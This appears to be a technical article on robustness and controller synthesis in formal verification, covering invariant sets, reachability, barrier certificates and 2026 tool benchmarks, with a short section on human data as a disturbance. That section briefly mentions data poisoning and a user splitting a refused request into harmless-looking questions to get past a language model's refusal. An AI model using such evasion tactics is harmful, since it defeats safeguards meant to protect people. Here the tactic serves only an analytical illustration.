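# Robustness to disturbances and controller synthesis in formal verification, and their extension to human data

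## Systems, disturbances, controllers and specifications

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification, a precise statement of which behaviours are acceptable. Testing an autopilot in a thousand simulated gusty flights checks only those flights, whereas a proof covers every flight whose gusts stay within a stated limit. In controller synthesis, an algorithm takes a model of the aircraft and the specification, and constructs an autopilot together with a proof that it meets the specification. Both ideas were first developed in computer science for software. *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Yin, Gao and Yu, 2024) surveys how engineers have since applied them to robots, vehicles and factories, where software interacts with physical processes.

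### The system equation and a small example

Time advances in steps. At each step the system has a state x, which holds whatever about the present matters for the future (for a car: position, heading, speed). Two things act on the state. One is the control input u, such as the steering angle. The other is the disturbance w, which covers every influence that the controller does not choose, such as a side wind or a patch of ice. The next state, written x⁺, is then

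x⁺ = f(x, u, w)

where f is a fixed rule. Gao, Abate and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Logic Trees for Model Checking and Control Synthesis*, write uncertain control systems in this form, with u and w each confined to a bounded set. A controller is a rule that picks u from what it has observed so far; the simplest kind uses only the current state.

Both u and w are inputs to f whose values the equation leaves open. They differ in who chooses those values. In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, Abate (2025) uses the computer science terms for this difference, calling a choice "angelic" if a controller makes it and "demonic" if an adversary does.

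One example is small enough to work by hand and still shows most of what can go wrong:

x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, with |u| ≤ 1 and |w| ≤ d

The state x is a single number, such as the lean of a balanced pole, and the safe set is |x| ≤ 2. The factor 1.2 makes the system unstable, since without control or disturbance any lean grows by a fifth per step. This is the one-dimensional case of the linear systems that *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (Trodden, Maestre and Ishii, 2025) studies. As in that paper, the controller's choice of u can depend on x but not on w.

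In this example, d = 0.1, x starts at 1, and the disturbance is +0.1 at every step. To cancel the lean, the controller below sets u = −1.2x, capped at full force (−1 or +1).

| Step | x with no control | u applied to reach this step | x with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 1 |
| 1 | 1.3 | −1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.66 | −0.36 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 2.092 | −0.12 | 0.1 |

Without control, the pole leaves the safe set at the third step. With control, the state settles at 0.1, the size of one push, because each push arrives after the controller has chosen its input for that step.

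The controller has to react, because no sequence of inputs fixed in advance can guarantee that this system stays safe. Suppose we run such an open-loop plan twice from the same start, once with every push at +0.1 and once with every push at −0.1. The plan contributes equally to both runs, so the gap between them depends only on the pushes, and after k steps it is 1.2ᵏ − 1. At k = 9 the gap is about 4.16, but the safe set is only 4 wide, so at least one run has left it. Yin and colleagues make the general point that an open-loop plan is enough for a system without disturbances, and that feedback becomes strictly necessary once there are any.

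Even with feedback, no controller could help if d were above 2, because whatever input it chose, a push of d to the left and a push of d to the right would lead to states more than 4 apart. So the largest disturbance this system can absorb is between 0.1 and 2, and finding it takes more than simulation.

### What a specification can require

A run of the system produces a trajectory, the sequence of states it passes through, and a specification defines which trajectories are acceptable. The simplest kind is a safety specification, which requires the state to stay within a given set. For the pole, this is "|x| ≤ 2 at every step". A reachability specification requires the state to reach a given set, often by a deadline, as in "|x| ≤ 0.2 within three steps". Robot tasks commonly combine the two by requiring the robot to reach a goal without touching an obstacle on the way.

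Requirements that recur need a richer language. Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli brought to the study of programs in 1977, adds the time operators *next*, *until*, *eventually* and *always* to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". These operators can be nested to express recurrence. "Eventually green" holds if the light is green at least once. "Always eventually green" means that at every moment the light is green or will be green later, so it is green infinitely often.

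Gao and colleagues give the example of a traffic light that cycles from red to red-and-yellow to green to yellow and back to red. The disturbance is a breakdown, which can happen at any point and turns the light dark. After repair, the light restarts at red. The light satisfies "always eventually green or dark", because avoiding both forever would mean cycling among red, red-and-yellow and yellow, and red-and-yellow leads only to green or dark. It does not satisfy "always eventually green", because the model allows it to break down at red and restart at red again and again, without ever turning green.

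A linear temporal logic formula applies to one trajectory at a time, so it cannot compare different possible futures. Yin and colleagues note that a requirement such as "The robot always has an escape route, whether or not it takes it" therefore needs a branching-time logic. Another extension, signal temporal logic, handles real-valued signals and can measure how well a trajectory meets a requirement, while linear temporal logic gives only a yes-or-no answer.

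### Verification, synthesis and the order of moves

In verification the controller is already there. Only w remains open, and the claim to prove is that for every allowed sequence of disturbances the trajectory meets the specification. In synthesis u is open as well, and the claim acquires a second quantifier. To keep the state inside a set C, the controller needs this property:

for every x in C there is a u such that, for all allowed w, f(x, u, w) is again in C.

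The order of the last two clauses matters. *Automaton-based Implicit Controlled Invariant Set Computation for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (Liu, Anevlavis and colleagues, 2021) compares this condition with the version that swaps them: for every x and every w there is a u. The swapped version describes a controller that can measure the disturbance before it acts. If the pole starts at x = 0 and must stay exactly there, a controller that measures w first can always keep it there by setting u = −w, provided that d is at most 1, but a controller that must choose u first has no input that works for both w = +0.1 and w = −0.1. A controller that can keep the state in a set without measuring w can also do so with the measurement, but the converse is not always true.

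Over many steps the quantifiers alternate: there is a first input such that for all first disturbances there is a second input such that for all second disturbances, and so on. Chess has the same structure, since "White can win" means that White has a move for which, whatever Black replies, White has another, and so on until White wins. A controller is then a winning strategy. *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann, 2017) describes the standard model as a game on a finite graph between the system and its environment. The algorithm either constructs a strategy or reports that none exists, in which case the engineer knows to use a stronger motor or relax the specification. Neider and colleagues also point out that the method needs a complete model of the environment, which engineers often cannot provide because real environments are complex and partly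 unknown at design time.

### Sound proofs from sets that are too large

No computer can try every disturbance sequence one by one, since there are infinitely many. It can push whole sets of states through the equation instead. The reachable set at a given time is the set of all states that the system can be in under some allowed disturbance. For the controlled pole with d = 0.1, starting from anywhere in the safe set, the reachable sets are

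[−2, 2] → [−1.5, 1.5] → [−0.9, 0.9] → [−0.18, 0.18] → [−0.1, 0.1]

It is enough to compute the endpoints. From x = 2, the next state is at most 2.4 − 1 + 0.1 = 1.5. The second interval lies inside the first, so no state that starts in the first interval ever leaves it, which proves safety for all time. The fourth interval proves that the system meets the deadline "|x| ≤ 0.2 within three steps".

Intervals on a line can be computed exactly, but *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) notes that exact reachable sets are computable only for special systems. Verification tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains the true one, and check whether it includes any unsafe states. If it does not, neither does the true set. *Power System CBFs* (2026), which applies the test to electricity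 networks, calls the resulting certificate sound, meaning that the method never declares an unsafe system safe. It also calls the certificate one-sided, because a failed check is inconclusive. The system may never reach any of the unsafe states in the over-approximation.

Rounding can cause a false alarm. With the pole's controller off and a start at x = 0.8, the true reachable set after three steps is about [1.02, 1.75], which is safe. A crude tool that rounds every interval outwards to multiples of 0.5 gets [0.5, 1.5], then [0.5, 2], then [0.5, 2.5], and the last of these extends outside the safe set. The rounding error from each step carries into the next, where the unstable dynamics stretch it. This accumulation is usually called the wrapping effect. *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (2025) describes it and lists the common remedies, all of which add computing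 time: shapes that fit the true set better, tighter relaxations, and splitting the starting set into pieces.

Soundness is also relative to the model. If the real pole has a factor of 1.3, a correct proof for a factor of 1.2 does not guarantee that the real system is safe. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling* addresses this by requiring a model whose reachable sets contain those of the real system. In practice, this often means allowing a large enough range for the disturbance w to cover the mismatch.

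### Four assumptions about the disturbance

What counts as generous enough depends on what one is willing to believe about w.

The pole's bound |w| ≤ d is an assumption of the first kind, in which w may take any value in a known bounded set, in any order. The guarantee then holds for every disturbance within the limit but doesn't apply outside it. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, observe that worst-case methods are often overly conservative and sometimes find no certificate, because the design must handle even the rarest gust.

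If the disturbance is random and its probability distribution is known, the analysis can weight each disturbance by how likely it is. Suppose that at each step, independently, w is 0 with probability 0.99 and otherwise a jolt of +3 or −3. No controller can withstand every disturbance with |w| ≤ 3, but the controlled pole, starting upright, gets through ten steps with probability 0.99¹⁰, about 90%. Similarly, if breakdowns of the traffic light are independent and less than certain at each step, the light turns green infinitely often with probability one. These results depend on the assumed distribution. If jolts actually occur with probability 0.1 at each step, the pole's chance of getting through ten steps drops to about 35%.

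More often the distribution of w is unknown and only measurements are available. Wu and colleagues assume a known f and a finite set of independent samples of w. They guarantee, with confidence at least 1 − δ over the draw of the samples, that a system that passes their procedure stays safe over a finite horizon with probability at least 1 − ε. A simpler example shows where the two probabilities come from. Suppose an engineer fixes the limit 0.1 in advance, measures w 299 times and never finds it larger. If the true chance of exceeding 0.1 were above 1%, 299 such measurements in a row would occur less than 5% of the time. So with 95% confidence the chance is at most 1%, and the pole stays safe for ten steps with probability at least 90%. Wu and colleagues need a stronger statistical argument because they fit the certificate to the samples, so it may suit those samples better than new disturbances.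 Both arguments fail if future disturbances follow a different distribution from the measured ones.

Finally, w may come from an adversary who watches the state. If the pole starts at x = 0 without control and a fair coin sets w to +0.1 or −0.1 at each step, the pole leaves the safe set by the ninth step with probability 1 in 256. An attacker who always pushes by 0.1 in the direction of the lean forces it out at the ninth step every time. Trodden and colleagues consider such an attacker, who injects false data into the control signal and monitors the state for the right moment to begin. They derive conditions under which the operator cannot keep the system safe even after detecting the attack.

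A worst-case guarantee already covers this attacker, as long as he stays within d, because the controller has to choose an input that works for all w. But while weather records can justify the choice of d for wind, for an attacker it has to be justified by something he is unable to do. His past behaviour is no evidence, since he can do nothing for 299 measurements and attack on the 300th.

### People as the source of the disturbance

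People already appear in these models as moving bodies. Yin and colleagues give the example of a robot in a space where passengers walk about freely, and treat the passengers as one more choice that the environment makes. A bound is not hard to defend there, since nobody walks at twenty metres per second. It is much less clear what to do when the disturbance is information that people supply to a machine which learns from it or responds to it. Such human data comes in four main kinds:

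- Demonstrations, where a person shows how to do a task. Someone guides a robot arm through pouring a glass of water and spills some, and the robot learns to spill.
- Labels, where a person states the right answer for an example. A tired radiologist marks a scan with a tumour as clear, and an image classifier trains on it.
- Preference judgements, where a person says which of two outputs is better. A rater picks the longer of two chatbot answers without noticing that it is wrong.
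- Messages in a conversation with a language model. A user splits a request that the model would refuse into six harmless-looking questions.

Each of these can be written as x⁺ = f(x, u, w). In training, x can be the model's parameters and w the error in the next label. In a conversation, x can be the exchange so far and w the user's next message. But a proof holds only for the disturbances it assumes, so one would first have to decide what to assume about the people who label, rate, demonstrate or converse.

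None of the four assumptions carries over automatically to human data. "At most 50 of these 10,000 labels are wrong" defines a bounded set, but somebody has to know that the limit is 50. Independent random errors are a poor description of raters who all misread the same instruction. Samples of past behaviour give little information about data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data, for the same reason that they give little about the patient attacker above. When w is a message to a language model, it is not obvious what its size would measure.

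## Worst-case disturbances in control theory and hybrid systems, 1960s to the 2020s

In the 1960s, engineers designing a controller for an uncertain system usually modelled the disturbance as random noise and minimised the average error. A few researchers instead assumed only a bound on the disturbance and asked what a controller could guarantee against the worst sequence within that bound. Their method gives the exact largest tolerable push, so far known only to lie between 0.1 and 2, for the pole from the small example, x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w with |u| ≤ 1 and |w| ≤ d.

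### Nature as an opponent

Witsenhausen wrote an MIT report on the subject, *Minimax Controls of Uncertain Systems* (1966), and then a journal paper that established the vocabulary, *A minimax control problem for sampled linear systems* (1968). The paper considers a linear system with a bounded control and a bounded disturbance, and a cost that depends on the state at a fixed final time. Witsenhausen called a control law's highest cost over all allowed disturbances its guaranteed performance. The task is to find the law that minimizes it. If the pole starts at x = 1 with d = 0.1 and the cost is the lean |x| one step later, the law "do nothing" has a guaranteed performance of 1.3, and the law "push back with full force" has 0.3, the lowest possible for any law.

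*A Worst Disturbance Design Criterion in the Theory of Analytical Control Systems*, a NASA memorandum by Carter from the same period, instead limits the disturbance's total energy, which the opponent can use in one strong gust or a long weak wind. For linear systems with a quadratic cost, both sides' best strategies are then linear functions of the state and can be found by solving a single matrix equation (a Riccati equation). H-infinity control, a standard design method since the 1980s, is based on the same kind of game. But an average or total cost doesn't directly show whether the pole stays within |x| ≤ 2, a question that requires working with sets.

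Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, asked when a controller can steer the state into a target set at a final time, or keep it inside a given set at every time (a "target tube"), whatever the disturbance. They were thinking of spacecraft re-entry and chemical plants, where engineers must meet a tolerance with certainty or where a range for the disturbance is easier to obtain than a distribution. To guarantee success, they wrote, one must treat "Nature" as "an active adversary". The controller and Nature take turns, and each knows all earlier moves.

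They solved the game backwards from the end. Suppose that the next state has to land in a set T′. The controller chooses before the push arrives, so it must aim at a smaller set E that leaves room for every push:

E = {z : z + w is in T′ for all allowed w}

The states from which the controller can hit E are

T = {x : f(x, u) is in E for some allowed u}

where f is the system equation without the disturbance. To keep the state safe throughout, one also intersects T with the safe set, and then repeats the procedure with T in the place of T′. The result is exact in both directions. From a state inside the final T the controller can always succeed, and from a state outside it Nature can always prevent success.

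### The largest safe set of the pole

For the pole, all these sets are intervals around zero, so it is enough to track the half-width r. If the next state has to satisfy |x| ≤ r, the controller aims at |z| ≤ r − d. With full force it can bring 1.2|x| down by 1, so it succeeds from every x with 1.2|x| − 1 ≤ r − d. Intersecting with the previous interval gives the recursion

r⁺ = min(r, (r + 1 − d)/1.2), starting from r = 2

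which continues as long as r is at least d. If r falls below d, no aim leaves enough room for the push and the next set is empty.

The interval |x| ≤ r stops shrinking when r = (r + 1 − d)/1.2, so r = 5(1 − d). At d = 0.6, r = 2, and the controller can keep the state safe from any starting point in the safe set. At d = 0.7, it can do so only from |x| ≤ 1.5. The condition r ≥ d becomes 5(1 − d) ≥ d, or d ≤ 5/6. For larger d, there is no starting point from which the controller can guarantee safety.

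| Largest push d | States from which the controller can stay safe forever |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2 to 2 |
| 0.6 | −2 to 2 |
| 0.7 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| 0.8 | −1 to 1 |
| 5/6 | −0.83 to 0.83 |
| 0.9 | none |

The last row is easy to confirm. If the pole starts upright with d = 0.9 and the opponent always pushes in the direction it leans, the controller's best response gives 0.9, 0.98, 1.08, 1.19, 1.33, 1.50, 1.69, 1.93 and 2.22, the last of which is outside.

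The sets in the table are robust controlled invariant sets, meaning that some controller can keep the state inside them whatever allowed disturbance occurs. Bertsekas (1972) gave the general theory in *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*. R(X) denotes the states in X from which some input keeps the next state in X for every allowed disturbance. A controller can keep the state in X forever exactly when R(X) = X. Bertsekas also showed that the controller needs only the current state to do this, not a clock or memory.

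To find the largest such set inside a safe set X, one computes R(X), R(R(X)) and so on, but stopping early can leave in states that are not safe forever. At d = 0.7 the half-width after k rounds is 1.5 + 0.5/1.2ᵏ, which approaches 1.5 but never reaches it. After ten rounds it is 1.58. A pole that starts at 1.55 is inside that interval and can be kept safe for ten steps, but an opponent who keeps pushing can force it out of X at the thirteenth. Bertsekas constructed a one-dimensional system in which even the limit contains states from which the controller can stay safe for any number of steps fixed in advance, but not forever. He proved that this cannot happen if the sets involved satisfy a compactness condition, which holds for the pole because its safe set and its inputs are closed and bounded and its equation is continuous. If there are finitely many states and inputs, the iteration ends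 after finitely many rounds, and symbolic abstraction makes use of this by covering a continuous system with a finite model.

The pole also shows the controller's disadvantage in moving first. If it could measure each push before choosing u, it would no longer need r ≥ d, because it could take the push into account. The limit would then rise from 5/6 to 1, and at d = 0.9 the controller could hold |x| ≤ 0.5. Bertsekas and Rhodes found the same disadvantage in pursuit games, where the evader plays the controller and the pursuer plays Nature. Some starting positions guarantee escape and others guarantee capture. Between them there may be a region where neither side can guarantee its outcome, and the side that must declare its move first loses.

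A controller does worse still when it sees the state only through a noisy sensor. If the pole's sensor errs by up to e, a controller designed to cancel the lean sets u = −1.2(x + v) with |v| ≤ e, and the next state is w − 1.2v. The sensor error acts like an extra push of up to 1.2e. Bertsekas and Rhodes treated imperfect measurements this way for linear systems in general. They combined the estimation error with the disturbance and shrank the target tube by the estimate's possible error. Their condition is then sufficient for success but no longer necessary, because the true errors depend on earlier disturbances and cannot take every combination of values the calculation allows.

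With more than one state variable, the sets have many sides. The step "for some allowed u" takes the most computation, because the computer has to eliminate u from a system of inequalities, and eliminating a single variable from m inequalities can leave up to m²/4. Bertsekas and Rhodes therefore proposed replacing each exact set with an ellipsoid inside it, which a centre and one matrix describe completely, and which also leads to linear control laws. The ellipsoid is smaller than the set it replaces, so the method may reject a system that a controller could keep safe. *Reachability Under State Constraints* (Kurzhanski and Varaiya, 2002) developed the use of ellipsoids further, also to reduce computation. *A mithrilian approach to safety and robustness of autonomous cyber-physical systems* (Anevlavis, 2022) avoids the iteration by constructing a robust controlled invariant set for a linear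 system in one step, in a larger space that contains the state and a finite sequence of future inputs. The tests go up to 200 state variables without disturbances but only up to 20 with them.

### Bounds that grow with the disturbance

An invariant set comes with a fixed d, and if a larger push arrives the proof has nothing to offer. Eduardo Sontag's input-to-state stability, which he introduced in 1989, describes how far the state strays as a function of whatever disturbance does arrive. A system has the property if, at every time t,

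|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(largest |w| so far)

The function β decays to zero over time, so the effect of the initial state fades. The function γ, called the gain, is zero at zero and increases with its argument. Small disturbances therefore have small effects, and if the disturbances decay to zero, so does the deviation.

Near the upright position, let the pole's controller use the gentle rule u = −0.7x. The closed loop is x⁺ = 0.5x + w. Each step halves the effect of everything that came before, so

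|x after k steps| ≤ 0.5ᵏ|x(0)| + (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) × largest |w|

and the bracket sums to 2. The gain is γ(d) = 2d: pushes of up to 0.1 leave a long-run lean of at most 0.2. The harsher rule u = −1.2x from the earlier table does better, with a long-run lean of 0.1, but it reaches full force at a lean of 0.83, while the gentle one has force in reserve up to 1/0.7, about 1.43. Beyond its own limit the rule would ask for a force that the motor doesn't have. For this pole the property can only hold locally, since at a lean above 5 even full force without any disturbance fails to bring it back.

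Proofs of input-to-state stability usually use a Lyapunov function V rather than summing a series. V measures distance from the target and decreases unless the disturbance is large compared with that distance. For the pole, V = |x| is enough, because after one step V is at most 0.5V + |w|, which is less than its previous value whenever |x| > 2|w|. Sontag and Yuan Wang proved in 1995 that a smooth system in continuous time is input-to-state stable if and only if such a function exists. A computer can find V for a linear system by solving a matrix equation, in time that grows roughly with the cube of the number of state variables, but there is no general method for nonlinear systems.

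The gain bound assumes that the largest push lasts forever, so it is loose for brief disturbances. A single jolt of 1.2 to a resting pole produces leans of 1.2, 0.6, 0.3 and so on, while the formula allows 2.4. However, the gains of connected machines can be multiplied. If the push on the pole comes from a second machine whose deviation is, in the long run, at most 0.4 times the pole's lean, then the pole's long-run lean is at most 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 times itself, so it must be zero. With 0.6 in place of 0.4, the product is 1.2 and the test is inconclusive. This small-gain test lets an engineer analyse the machines in a network one at a time, without computing a reachable set for the whole network.

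### Hybrid systems and Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Most engineered systems also switch between modes. A spacecraft approaching a station uses one control law from a kilometre down to a hundred metres away and another closer in, and if something goes wrong, it shuts off its thrusters and drifts. Computer scientists call this a hybrid system, which has a finite set of modes, a differential equation for each, and guards, the conditions under which the system may or must change mode. A switch can be the controller's choice or a disturbance, as when a fault forces the spacecraft to shut off its thrusters.

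Around 2000 Claire Tomlin, John Lygeros and Shankar Sastry brought the two-player game to hybrid systems, in continuous time. For the pole, take ẋ = 0.2x + u + w, where ẋ is the rate of change of the lean. Let l(x) = 2 − |x| be the margin to the edge of the safe set, negative outside it. Let V(x, t) be the smallest margin that occurs between time t and a final time T, when the controller plays to keep the margin large and the opponent plays to make it small. A negative V means that the opponent can force the pole out. The function V solves the Hamilton-Jacobi equation

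∂V/∂t + min{0, H} = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x)

H = max over u of min over w of ∇V · f(x, u, w)

Here H is the rate at which V would change along the motion if both sides played optimally. The lecture slides *Introduction to Reachability to Share* explain the "min with 0" for the simpler case of one player. The min freezes a trajectory in the calculation once it enters the target set. Otherwise, a trajectory that entered the set and left before T could count as never having entered.

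For a pole leaning to the right, V initially falls by one for each unit of lean, so H = −0.2x + 1 − d. Where x is below 5(1 − d), H is positive, the minimum is 0 and V does not change. Where x is larger, V falls as the calculation runs backwards in time, and the edge of the safe region moves inwards. At d = 0.7 the edge starts at 2, reaches 1.57 after ten units of time and approaches 1.5, the same limit as before. However, it no longer matters which side moves first, and the controller can keep the pole within a safe set for every d below 1. The controller now reacts at every instant, and because u and w are added in the equation, neither side's best choice depends on the other's.

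Terminology in this field varies. The course text *HJ reachability* uses "avoid set", or inevitable collision set, for the states from which every control leads into the danger zone. Other authors use "reachable set" for what a helpful input can reach. In *A Robust Controlled Backward Reach Tube with Analytic Solution*, Mitchell (2020) proposed the term "robust controlled backward reach tube" for problems with an adversarial input, by analogy with robust controlled invariant sets. "Backward" means that the computation starts from the target, and "tube" means that arrival at any time within an interval counts.

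No other method in this tradition handles such general dynamics with so little conservatism, because V describes the exact boundary between winning and losing states. A computer stores V on a grid, and the result approaches the exact answer as the grid gets finer. But on any given grid the computed boundary may err in either direction, so the result is an accurate approximation, not a proof. The grid also limits the number of state variables. With 100 points per axis, three variables need a million values and six need 10¹², or eight terabytes. Researchers have trained neural networks to represent V in higher dimensions, but they must then verify the network.

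### Pushing sets forward

If the controller already exists, there is no game to solve, only w to account for. For a linear closed loop x⁺ = Ax + w, the reachable sets follow the recursion

next set = A × (current set) ⊕ W

where W is the set of allowed disturbances and ⊕ adds every point of one set to every point of the other. The difficulty is to find a shape for which a computer can do both operations cheaply and without loss. Boxes fail at the first because of the wrapping effect. Take a square of half-width 1 that the system turns by 45 degrees at each step. The smallest upright box around the turned square is √2 times as wide, and the next one √2 times wider again. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, while the box has grown sixteenfold.

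Zonotopes, which Antoine Girard introduced for this purpose in 2005, avoid the loss. A zonotope consists of a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, gₚ, called generators, and contains every point

c + a₁g₁ + … + aₚgₚ, with each aᵢ between −1 and 1

Multiplying the set by A means multiplying the centre and each generator by A. Adding a disturbance set means appending its generators to the list. The square above has two generators, (1, 0) and (0, 1), which return to their original values after eight turns. If each step also adds a small square of disturbance, the list grows by two generators per step and has 18 at the end, and the set is still exact. With n variables and a few times n generators, multiplying by a full matrix takes on the order of n³ operations per step, far fewer than a grid needs.

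The computed set is conservative for three reasons. First, the list of generators would grow without limit, so tools cap its length and enclose the smallest ones in a box. Second, time is continuous, so the set has to cover the motion between steps as well as the states at each step. Third, most systems are nonlinear. Matthias Althoff handled this by replacing the dynamics near the centre of the current set with a linear approximation and treating a bound on the error as an additional disturbance. The error grows with the size of the set. For x² on an interval of half-width s, the tangent at the centre is off by up to s², so halving the interval cuts the maximum error to a quarter. Splitting large sets therefore helps, but halving a box along each of seven axes produces 128 boxes.

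Switches also cause trouble, because the part of a zonotope that lies on a guard is generally not a zonotope, so the tool has to enclose it in a larger set.

An alternative to storing the set is to ask only how far it extends in a direction ℓ. This number is the support function of the set, and for the linear system it obeys

next extent in direction ℓ = current extent in direction Aᵀℓ + extent of W in direction ℓ

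For the pole under u = −0.7x, the extent e follows e⁺ = 0.5e + d and settles at 2d, the correct value. The idea goes back to the beginning of the subject, when Witsenhausen based his 1968 algorithm on support functions because they are easier to determine than other descriptions of reachable sets. If the specification concerns one quantity, computing the extent in one direction is enough, however many variables the system has.

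### Barriers instead of reachable sets

In 2004 Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie proposed a way to prove safety without computing which states a system can reach. A barrier certificate is a function B of the state with three properties: B ≤ 0 at every starting state, B > 0 at every unsafe state, and wherever B = 0, its rate of change along trajectories is never positive under any allowed disturbance. The third property prevents trajectories that start with B ≤ 0 from crossing the boundary B = 0, so they never reach an unsafe state. For this to hold, the gradient of B must also be nonzero on the boundary, or the rate condition must hold in a neighbourhood of it. In a hybrid system each mode has its own function, and a switch between modes must never turn a non-positive value into a positive one.

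Take the continuous-time pole under the gentle rule, ẋ = −0.5x + w, with d = 0.5, starts in |x| ≤ 1 and |x| ≥ 2 unsafe. Try B = x² − 1. Its rate of change is 2x(−0.5x + w) = −x² + 2xw, and the proof has to show that x² − 2xw is not negative. It can be rewritten as

x² − 2xw = ½(x − 2w)² + ½(x² − 1) + 2(0.25 − w²)

The first term is a square, the second is non-negative on and outside the boundary, and the third is non-negative for every allowed push, so the proof holds for all time.

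Computers search for such identities by sum-of-squares optimisation. The user fixes the degree of B, and the solver looks for coefficients that let each condition be written as a sum of squares plus non-negative multiples of the known bounds. This problem is convex, so every local optimum is global, but its size grows quickly with the number of variables and the degree. The central matrix has 66 rows for a polynomial of degree four in 10 variables, 1,326 rows for degree four in 50 variables, and 23,426 rows for degree six in 50 variables. The method is conservative because it can find only certificates of the chosen form. A search that fails at degree four may succeed at degree six, and a system may be safe even if no such certificate exists at any degree.

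Prajna and Jadbabaie's certificate checks a controller that somebody else has designed. From 2014 on, Aaron Ames and colleagues turned it into a design tool, the control barrier function. By custom the sign is reversed, so the safe set is h(x) ≥ 0, and the condition asks only that some input exists:

for every safe x there is a u such that, for all allowed w, the rate of change of h is at least −α·h(x)

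with a constant α > 0 (or, more generally, an increasing function of h). The state may approach the boundary, but it has to slow down as it gets there. At run time the condition works as a filter. An operator or another program proposes an input, and the filter replaces it by the nearest one that satisfies the inequality.

For the continuous-time pole with d = 0.7, take the interval |x| ≤ 1.5 and, on the right-hand side, h = 1.5 − x with α = 1. The inequality becomes

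u ≤ (1.5 − x) − 0.2x − 0.7

An operator who wants to leave the motor off proposes u = 0. At x = 0.5 the limit is 0.2, so the filter allows it. At x = 1 the limit is −0.4, so the filter applies −0.4 instead. At x = 1.5 the limit is −1, the motor's full force. The more obvious choice h = 2 − x fails because at x = 2 it would need u ≤ −1.1, which is more force than the motor has. The filter solves only a small optimisation problem at each instant, even for systems with many variables. The difficult part is finding a valid h beforehand, and finding the one with the largest safe set amounts to solving the Hamilton-Jacobi game. Engineers often guess an h for a smaller set, and the controller then turns back earlier than it needs to. Researchers have since tried similar filters on conversations with language models.

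Shishir Kolathaya and Ames combined this line of work with Sontag's in 2019 with input-to-state safety. If a designer ignores the disturbance, the state may leave the safe set, but only up to a distance that depends on the size of w. Without the term 0.7 in the filter above, the lean obeys ẋ ≤ (1.5 − x) + w and can never exceed 1.5 + d. With pushes of up to 0.4, the pole reaches at most 1.9, which is outside the interval that the filter protects but inside the true safe set. With α = 2, it strays at most half as far past 1.5, to 1.7.

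### What the tools manage in 2026

Since 2017, developers of verification tools have taken part in ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition that publishes run times on shared problems but does not rank the entrants. The July 2026 reports cover linear dynamics (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*) and nonlinear dynamics (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). Two tools, CORA (from Althoff's group in Munich) and JuliaReach, entered both categories, and both propagate sets.

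| Problem | State variables | What is uncertain | CORA | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat spreading in a block | 125,000 | starting temperature | 1,193 s | no result |
| The same, finer mesh | 1,000,000 | starting temperature | no result | no result |
| Vibrating beam | 2,000 | load, constant over time | 37 s | 3.7 s |
| Vibrating beam | 2,000 | load, free to vary | 68 s | 869 s |
| Spacecraft, abort at minute 120 | 4 | starting position | 11 s | 1.2 s |
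| Spacecraft, abort at any time up to minute 240 | 4 | starting position and time of abort | 239 s | no result |
| Car following a planned path (nonlinear) | 10 | steering, acceleration and sensor errors | 152 s | 32 s, errors in steering and acceleration constant |
| Enzyme model (nonlinear) | 7 | starting concentrations, ±0.1 | 248 s | 0.9 s |

The heat problem is the largest, but it has no disturbance after the start, and its specification concerns only the temperature at the centre of the block, so support functions suit it well. The beam is more informative about disturbances. Its load may lie anywhere between 9,900 and 10,100, and the two rows differ only in whether the load may change over time. Allowing it to change multiplies JuliaReach's run time by more than 200, because the tool has to cut its time step from 9 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹. Checking the beam only at discrete instants takes JuliaReach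 6.5 seconds, but the result does not cover the motion in between. The car's 32 seconds also need caution, because JuliaReach supports disturbances that vary over time for the linear beam but not for this nonlinear problem. It treats the car's disturbances as unknown constants, and a proof against a constant steering error does not cover one that alternates. CORA and a third tool, DynIbex, which took 573 seconds, verified the car against errors that vary freely.

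Tool developers tune their settings to the published problems, which makes their tools look better than they are. To correct for this, Althoff and colleagues had the server generate new random linear systems, with unsafe sets close to the reachable sets. CORA solved these problems automatically for systems with up to 5,000 state variables, taking 27 seconds for the largest.

When a system involves switching or nonlinearity, its number of variables is a poor guide to how hard it is to analyze. The spacecraft has four variables, but its four-hour abort window makes it harder for CORA than a beam with 2,000 variables. On the enzyme model, CORA's time rises from 9 to 17 to 248 seconds as the uncertainty in the starting concentrations grows from ±0.01 to ±0.05 to ±0.1. On a pair of coupled oscillators with five variables, JuliaReach took 0.4 seconds and CORA took 571. CORA's developers also had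 to split the starting set into 13 pieces and add two artificial guards by hand to keep the error from growing uncontrollably.

Methods that look for an invariant instead of following the motion did well where one exists. The tool PRoTECT, which searches for polynomial barrier certificates, proved the enzyme model safe for unlimited time in 4.4 seconds, whereas the set-propagation tools stop at time 20. It cannot attempt the car, whose equations contain a cosine. On the coupled oscillators it found a certificate in 338 seconds, but Geretti and colleagues report that the solver was numerically unstable and that the certificate holds only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁷. That leaves a small gap between what the solver returned and a proof. The cleanest contrast is a chemical reaction with three concentrations:

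ẋ = −αx + βyz, ẏ = αx − βyz − γy², ż = γy²

The right-hand sides add up to zero, so the total x + y + z never changes. The theorem prover KeYmaera X proved this exactly, for all values of the constants, in 0.2 seconds. The set-propagation tools took between 25 and 6,432 seconds to confine the same total to an interval of width 10⁻⁵.

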